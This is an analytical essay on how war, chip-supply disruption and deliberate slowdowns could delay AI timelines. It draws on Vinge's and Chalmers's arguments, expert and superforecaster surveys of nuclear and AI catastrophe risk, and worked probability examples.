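"The Golden Age" is the optimistic future. World population falls peacefully, to about three billion in the foundation's summary, and everyone reaches a high standard of living. Vinge was hopeful because people can change their behaviour within a generation when they have education, information and ways to communicate. The internet was already spreading these. He also wanted research into extending human life, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to care about that future.

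Vinge found "The Wheel of Time", a future in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, much more plausible than the Golden Age. The collapses happen because nature is violent, technology can be destructive, and even the best planning eventually fails. He admitted that nobody knows how deep they would be or how long recovery would take. His diagrams covered tens of thousands of years, which strengthens the argument because even rare disasters become likely over that long. A disaster with a 0.01% chance each year is more than 99% likely to happen at least once in 50,000 years. But its chance of happening before 2050 is about 0.2%, so the Wheel of Time could be right about the distant future and have almost no bearing on AI timelines.

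Vinge (2013) claimed in *MADness* that war between great powers stood out from other dangers because it was both likely within a few decades and able to destroy civilisation. He accepted that such a war would benefit nobody and that the United States and the Soviet Union had sincerely tried to avoid one. But the twentieth century is the only test case, and he thought people survived it more through luck than wisdom. Political causes of war can build up over many years, as they did before 1914, while automated weapon systems act faster than anyone can think.

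Vinge didn't give a number for "likely", and people use such words very differently. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. In the same paper, 110 experts on nuclear risk gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. Vinge was either much more pessimistic than most of these experts or using the word loosely.

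### The condition that most timelines leave out

A forecaster who extends a trend in computing power or time horizons assumes that whatever sustained the trend will continue, including working chip factories and enough peace to ship the chips. Few forecasters mention this assumption, though AI Impacts rules out major disruption to science in its question about tasks. The AI Futures Project's condition would also exclude a major war, but the group explained the condition in terms of governments slowing AI down.

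The philosopher David Chalmers stated the condition more clearly in *The Singularity* (2010), which divides Good's argument into three premises: people will create AI at least as intelligent as a human, AI more intelligent than any human will follow, and AI far beyond that will come soon after. He adds "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that prevents people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might destroy the necessary technology, or people might decide that a singularity would be bad and stop the research.

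Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it stops people from using a capacity they have to build the machine. He deliberately avoided the broader definition, anything that prevents a singularity, because his argument would then predict only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. A nuclear war could be a defeater, so it would not refute his argument. Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, in which researchers never find the right algorithms, would refute it, because researchers would lack the capacity to build the machine and his first premise would be false.

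Chalmers thought that facts about AI alone could not rule defeaters out, so a forecaster has to estimate their probability some other way. To see how much they matter, suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a war that halts AI development. Then

chance of such a war within n years = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

From the end of 2026, this gives about 4% over the four years to 2030 and 21% over the 24 years to 2050. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* illustrates how small risks accumulate with a frequent flyer who has a 1-in-100 chance of a long delay on each flight, and so a 63% chance of at least one in 100 flights. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive, so the condition matters much more to his forecast than to a forecast for 2030.

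A 21% chance of such a war by 2050 generally lowers a 2050 forecast by less than 21%, because a war in 2045 can't prevent AI that arrived in 2035. If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050 without a war, spread evenly over the 24 years, multiplying by the 79% chance of no war gives 39%. Including the cases where AGI arrives before the war raises that to 44%. If arrival remains equally likely each year after 2050, the median becomes three or four years later. A forecaster who spreads the same 50% over the four years to 2030 would lower it only to 49%. Both calculations assume that the war stops AI development until after the forecast date, so a shorter delay would matter less.

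The 1% is only an illustration, and recent surveys of nuclear risk imply lower rates. The table converts two results from Williams and colleagues into yearly chances. It also includes a 2005 survey they cite, in which Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack.

| Basis for the yearly chance | Yearly chance | Over 4 years | Over 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
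| Superforecasters in 2024: 1% chance of ten million deaths before 2045 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Experts in 2024: 5% chance of the same | 0.26% | 1% | 6% |
| Illustration | 1% | 4% | 21% |
| Lugar's experts in 2005: 20% chance of any nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% | 9% | 41% |

At the superforecasters' rate, war hardly affects even a 2050 forecast. The highest rate is too high for this purpose because it includes attacks that would leave most of the world's laboratories untouched. But a war could also halt AI development without killing ten million people. In 2024 the median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, or roughly 5% a year. If one in five such invasions halted AI development, that risk alone would account for the illustrative 1% a year.

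### How do people estimate risks that have never happened?

People who forecast nuclear war can draw on past crises, rough counts of each country's weapons, and the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Researchers also use formal models and war games, but all these methods have limitations, according to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*.

The historical record is less informative than it looks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most participants in its 2022 tournament who discussed a base rate for nuclear catastrophe put it at zero, since the bombs dropped on Japan did not kill a tenth of humanity. Others counted every hostile use, which gives one or two events in 77 years. Some used the "rule of three", which estimates the highest yearly rate that is still reasonably consistent with an event never having happened:

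3 ÷ 77 years = 3.9% a year

A record of 77 years without a catastrophe rules out very few estimates of the yearly risk. The chance of such a record was 46% if the yearly risk was 1%, and 93% if it was 0.1%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, even though the two risks differ tenfold.

Other participants counted near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and estimated how likely each was to end in war. If there were ten, the chance that at least one would end in war was 18% if each had a 2% chance of escalating, and 65% if each had a 10% chance. Nobody knows the right figure, and governments may still be keeping some near misses secret. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on nuclear risk in 2022, forecasters gave a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year. They thought this was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War, and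 that an accident or false alarm was the most likely cause of escalation.

An intelligence explosion has no such record, so nobody can count near misses or the years that people have lived safely with superhuman AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, the tournament's teams instead argued about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill so many people.

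In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives median forecasts from 13 nuclear experts, about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
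| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear extinction | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters thought that a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors in the Southern Hemisphere and in remote places that nobody would target. An AI might kill people there too, though some participants doubted it would have any reason to hunt them down.

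The experts' estimate of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was twice the superforecasters', and their estimate for an AI catastrophe was almost six times as high. The smaller gap on nuclear risk suggests that even weak historical evidence helps people agree. But for extinction, the experts' estimates were between seven and eight times the superforecasters' for both nuclear weapons and AI. History provides little evidence about nuclear extinction, because nobody has tested the models of nuclear winter. Some participants believed that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would.

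The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and disease, so the forecasts partly reflect how dangerous someone thinks the world is in general. A reader commented on the announcement that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect on tournament participants was probably smaller. Even so, the exact value of a figure like 0.074% is unreliable.

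The 2024 survey gives another reason for caution. Its superforecasters gave a 1% chance of nuclear weapons killing ten million people before 2045, while those in the tournament gave a 1.83% chance of them killing more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. The much larger disaster should be less likely, and five extra years don't explain the difference. Different people were surveyed at different times, so one group may just have been more worried than the other.

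Forecasts of AI catastrophe also depend on when forecasters expect AGI. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.225% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, their median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%. The AI experts' medians for the same two questions were 2% and 6%. Superforecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022, so they would probably give higher figures today if nothing else had changed their minds.

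Only catastrophes that come before advanced AI can delay it. A catastrophe caused by superhuman AI would come after the arrival being forecast. War could also become more likely after that point, because rapid technological progress could bring new weapons of mass destruction, a danger that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists. Adding up the risk from every kind of catastrophe would therefore overstate how much a timeline should shift.

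### A race for AI could cause a war

The calculation with a constant 1% treats war as unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that competition between the United States and China could make war more likely. Military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that feared losing might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union already partly automated retaliation with its "dead hand" system. AI capability is also much harder to count than missiles, so two countries might each expect to win a war. If one country seemed about to build superintelligence, its rival might fear a permanent loss of power.

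*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that such a rival might attack first because it could decide that a limited strike on data centres was less dangerous than letting the project succeed, especially if it doubted that the other side would respond with nuclear weapons. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI might help a country find and destroy its opponent's nuclear weapons before they could be launched. Countries that feared this would have to react faster and to less certain warnings.

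Rendall and colleagues also present reasons to doubt these dangers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countries could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Others expect spies to erase any country's lead, and AI might help monitor arms-control agreements. The nuclear survey provides some evidence too, since the median participant would not have changed their estimate of nuclear risk if ballistic-missile submarines became easier to detect. But the survey had no question about a country that expected to lose its whole deterrent within months, which is closer to the scenario in the race arguments.

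If these arguments are right, war matters even for short timelines. Suppose that the yearly chance of war is 1% in normal times but rises to 5% in the two years before superhuman AI arrives. If AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2030, the chance that war comes first is

1 − 0.99² × 0.95² = 12%

This is three times the 4% that the constant rate gives. For AI that would otherwise arrive at the end of 2050, the chance rises from 21% to 28%, a smaller proportional increase. The 5% is invented, but the example shows that a forecaster can safely ignore war before 2030 only if the race doesn't make war much more likely.

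### War and the supply of chips

A war over Taiwan could delay AI even if no nuclear weapons were used, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Companies would still have the chips they already owned. In Cotra's example, computing power and better algorithms each contribute half of the growth in effective compute. If training compute stopped growing, progress would continue at half its old pace, so work that would have taken four more years would take eight. The delay would be longer if a shortage of chips for experiments also slowed progress on algorithms.

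Whether this would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on who is right about chips and researchers. Models of a software-only explosion assume a fixed stock of chips, so if they are right, cutting off new supplies after AI research was fully automated would not stop the explosion. A forecaster who expects full automation in 2027 therefore has less reason to worry about Taiwan than one who expects it in 2045. War could even speed up AI progress if governments spent heavily on military AI.

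Vinge described a worse possibility in a 2005 scenario called "The Machines Stop". He thought a single software failure was unlikely to disable every computer, because people use many different programs. But nearly all modern technology relies on semiconductors, and an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon could destroy chips that companies already had.

These risks also overlap. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought an invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. If it raised the chance from 5% to 10%, and an invasion had a 25% chance of happening, then half of the original 5% would come from futures with an invasion:

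0.25 × 10% = 2.5%

A forecaster who makes one deduction for a chip shortage and another for nuclear war would therefore count some of the same futures twice.

### Delay without a catastrophe

Governments could also agree to delay AI. This would still be a defeater in Chalmers's sense, because people would choose not to use their ability to build the machine. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety on its own and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race. They argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, which would make an agreement easier.

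An agreement could delay AI yet make it more likely to arrive eventually. In the race example, war had a 12% chance of coming before AI in 2030. Suppose an agreement delays AI until the end of 2035 but reduces the yearly chance of war to 0.5%. The chance of war over those nine years is then 4%. The advantage over racing depends on how much the agreement reduces tension. If the yearly chance of war stayed at 1%, the chance over nine years would be 9%, and the advantage would be much smaller.

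A slowdown would also make forecasts harder to judge. If someone predicts superhuman AI by 2030 assuming no deliberate slowdown, and governments then agree to one, the lack of superhuman AI in 2030 would not show that the prediction was wrong. A war would have the same effect on a forecast that assumed peace. Forecasts are easier to check if forecasters also publish the probability that their conditions will hold. If they gave a slowdown a 5% chance and it happened, that estimate would count against them, even if they were right about the technology.
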